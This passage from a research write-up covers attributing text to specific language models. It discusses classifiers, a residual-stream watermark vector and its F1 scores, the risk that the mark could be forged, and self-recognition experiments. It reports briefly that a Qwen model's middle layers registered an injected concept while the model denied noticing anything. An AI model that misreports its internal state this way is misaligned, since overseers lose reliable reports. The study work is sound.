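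The rows also show that the classifiers did not learn what is unique to one model. The Llama 3.1 8B classifier was slightly more accurate on Ministral's summaries than on Llama's own, and it classified most of the sibling models' summaries as Llama's too. It would therefore give many false positives if it were used to identify text written by Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier trained only to separate Llama 3.1 8B from its siblings would be a fairer test of a model-specific signature.

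### Adding a mark

Ardoin and colleagues also deliberately created a signature. They generated a random vector that was 99.7% zeros, leaving about 12 non-zero numbers out of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. They added this vector to the residual stream at the middle layer every time the model produced a token. The vector has no intended meaning, but it slightly changes which words the model chooses.

To test the mark, the researchers ran two copies of the same model with different vectors on 1,000 prompts. An unmodified copy then read the texts, and a small neural network was trained on that copy's activations to identify which vector had produced each text. The network classified each token separately, and a majority vote decided the label for the whole text. The scores below are F1, where 100 is perfect.

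| Model | Answers to questions | Continuations of news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.5 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.3 | 83.8 |

The paper's claim of over 98% accuracy holds for the two larger models but not for the smaller ones. Attribution became harder as the researchers increased the number of vectors to 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, thorough paraphrasing reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 89.3%. The mark had little effect on the Llama models' general knowledge scores, but it lowered Ministral's by about 6%.

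The reader's activations contained a trace of the vector itself. Without training a network, the researchers could compare those activations with the two vectors and pick the closer one, which was right for 84.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's texts. Surprisingly, a random direction can still be detected after being turned into words and read back.

The two copies have the same weights and would write alike without the mark, so the experiment shows that a developer can make them distinguishable, not that either has a natural signature. If both copies happened to write the same sentence, the mark couldn't show which one had written it, because the sentence would carry the same evidence in either case. The researchers also warn that anyone who learned the vector and the layer could forge the mark.

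### A signal the model may not use

In both of Ardoin and colleagues' experiments, a separate classifier, trained on labelled examples, identified who had written each text. Nobody asked the language models themselves. Earlier results suggest that their answers would have been much worse. When Ackerman and Panickssery asked Llama 3 8B about the authorship of summaries of BBC stories, without showing it the stories, it was right only 40.6% of the time. The classifier for the very similar Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.2 on much the same task. The two studies prepared their texts differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

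Information can also weaken on its way to the output. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that the middle layers of a Qwen model contained evidence that someone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation. The final layers weakened this evidence, and by default the model denied noticing anything. The same could happen to information about authorship, although a classifier can also find patterns in one layer that no later layer uses.

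Removing the signal, as Ackerman and Panickssery did with their steering vector, would help show whether the model uses it. Training the model to report the signal wouldn't show this, because the training may install a new mechanism instead of revealing one the model already had. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes this point about a Qwen model that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned to detect steering, which it then did 95.5% of the time without false alarms.

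The marked copies would allow a clean test because their weights are identical. An experimenter could leave one copy's vector switched on, show that copy texts by both, and ask which ones it wrote. If it claimed both kinds equally often, it would not be using the mark to recognise its own texts, even though the classifier can use the mark to identify them.
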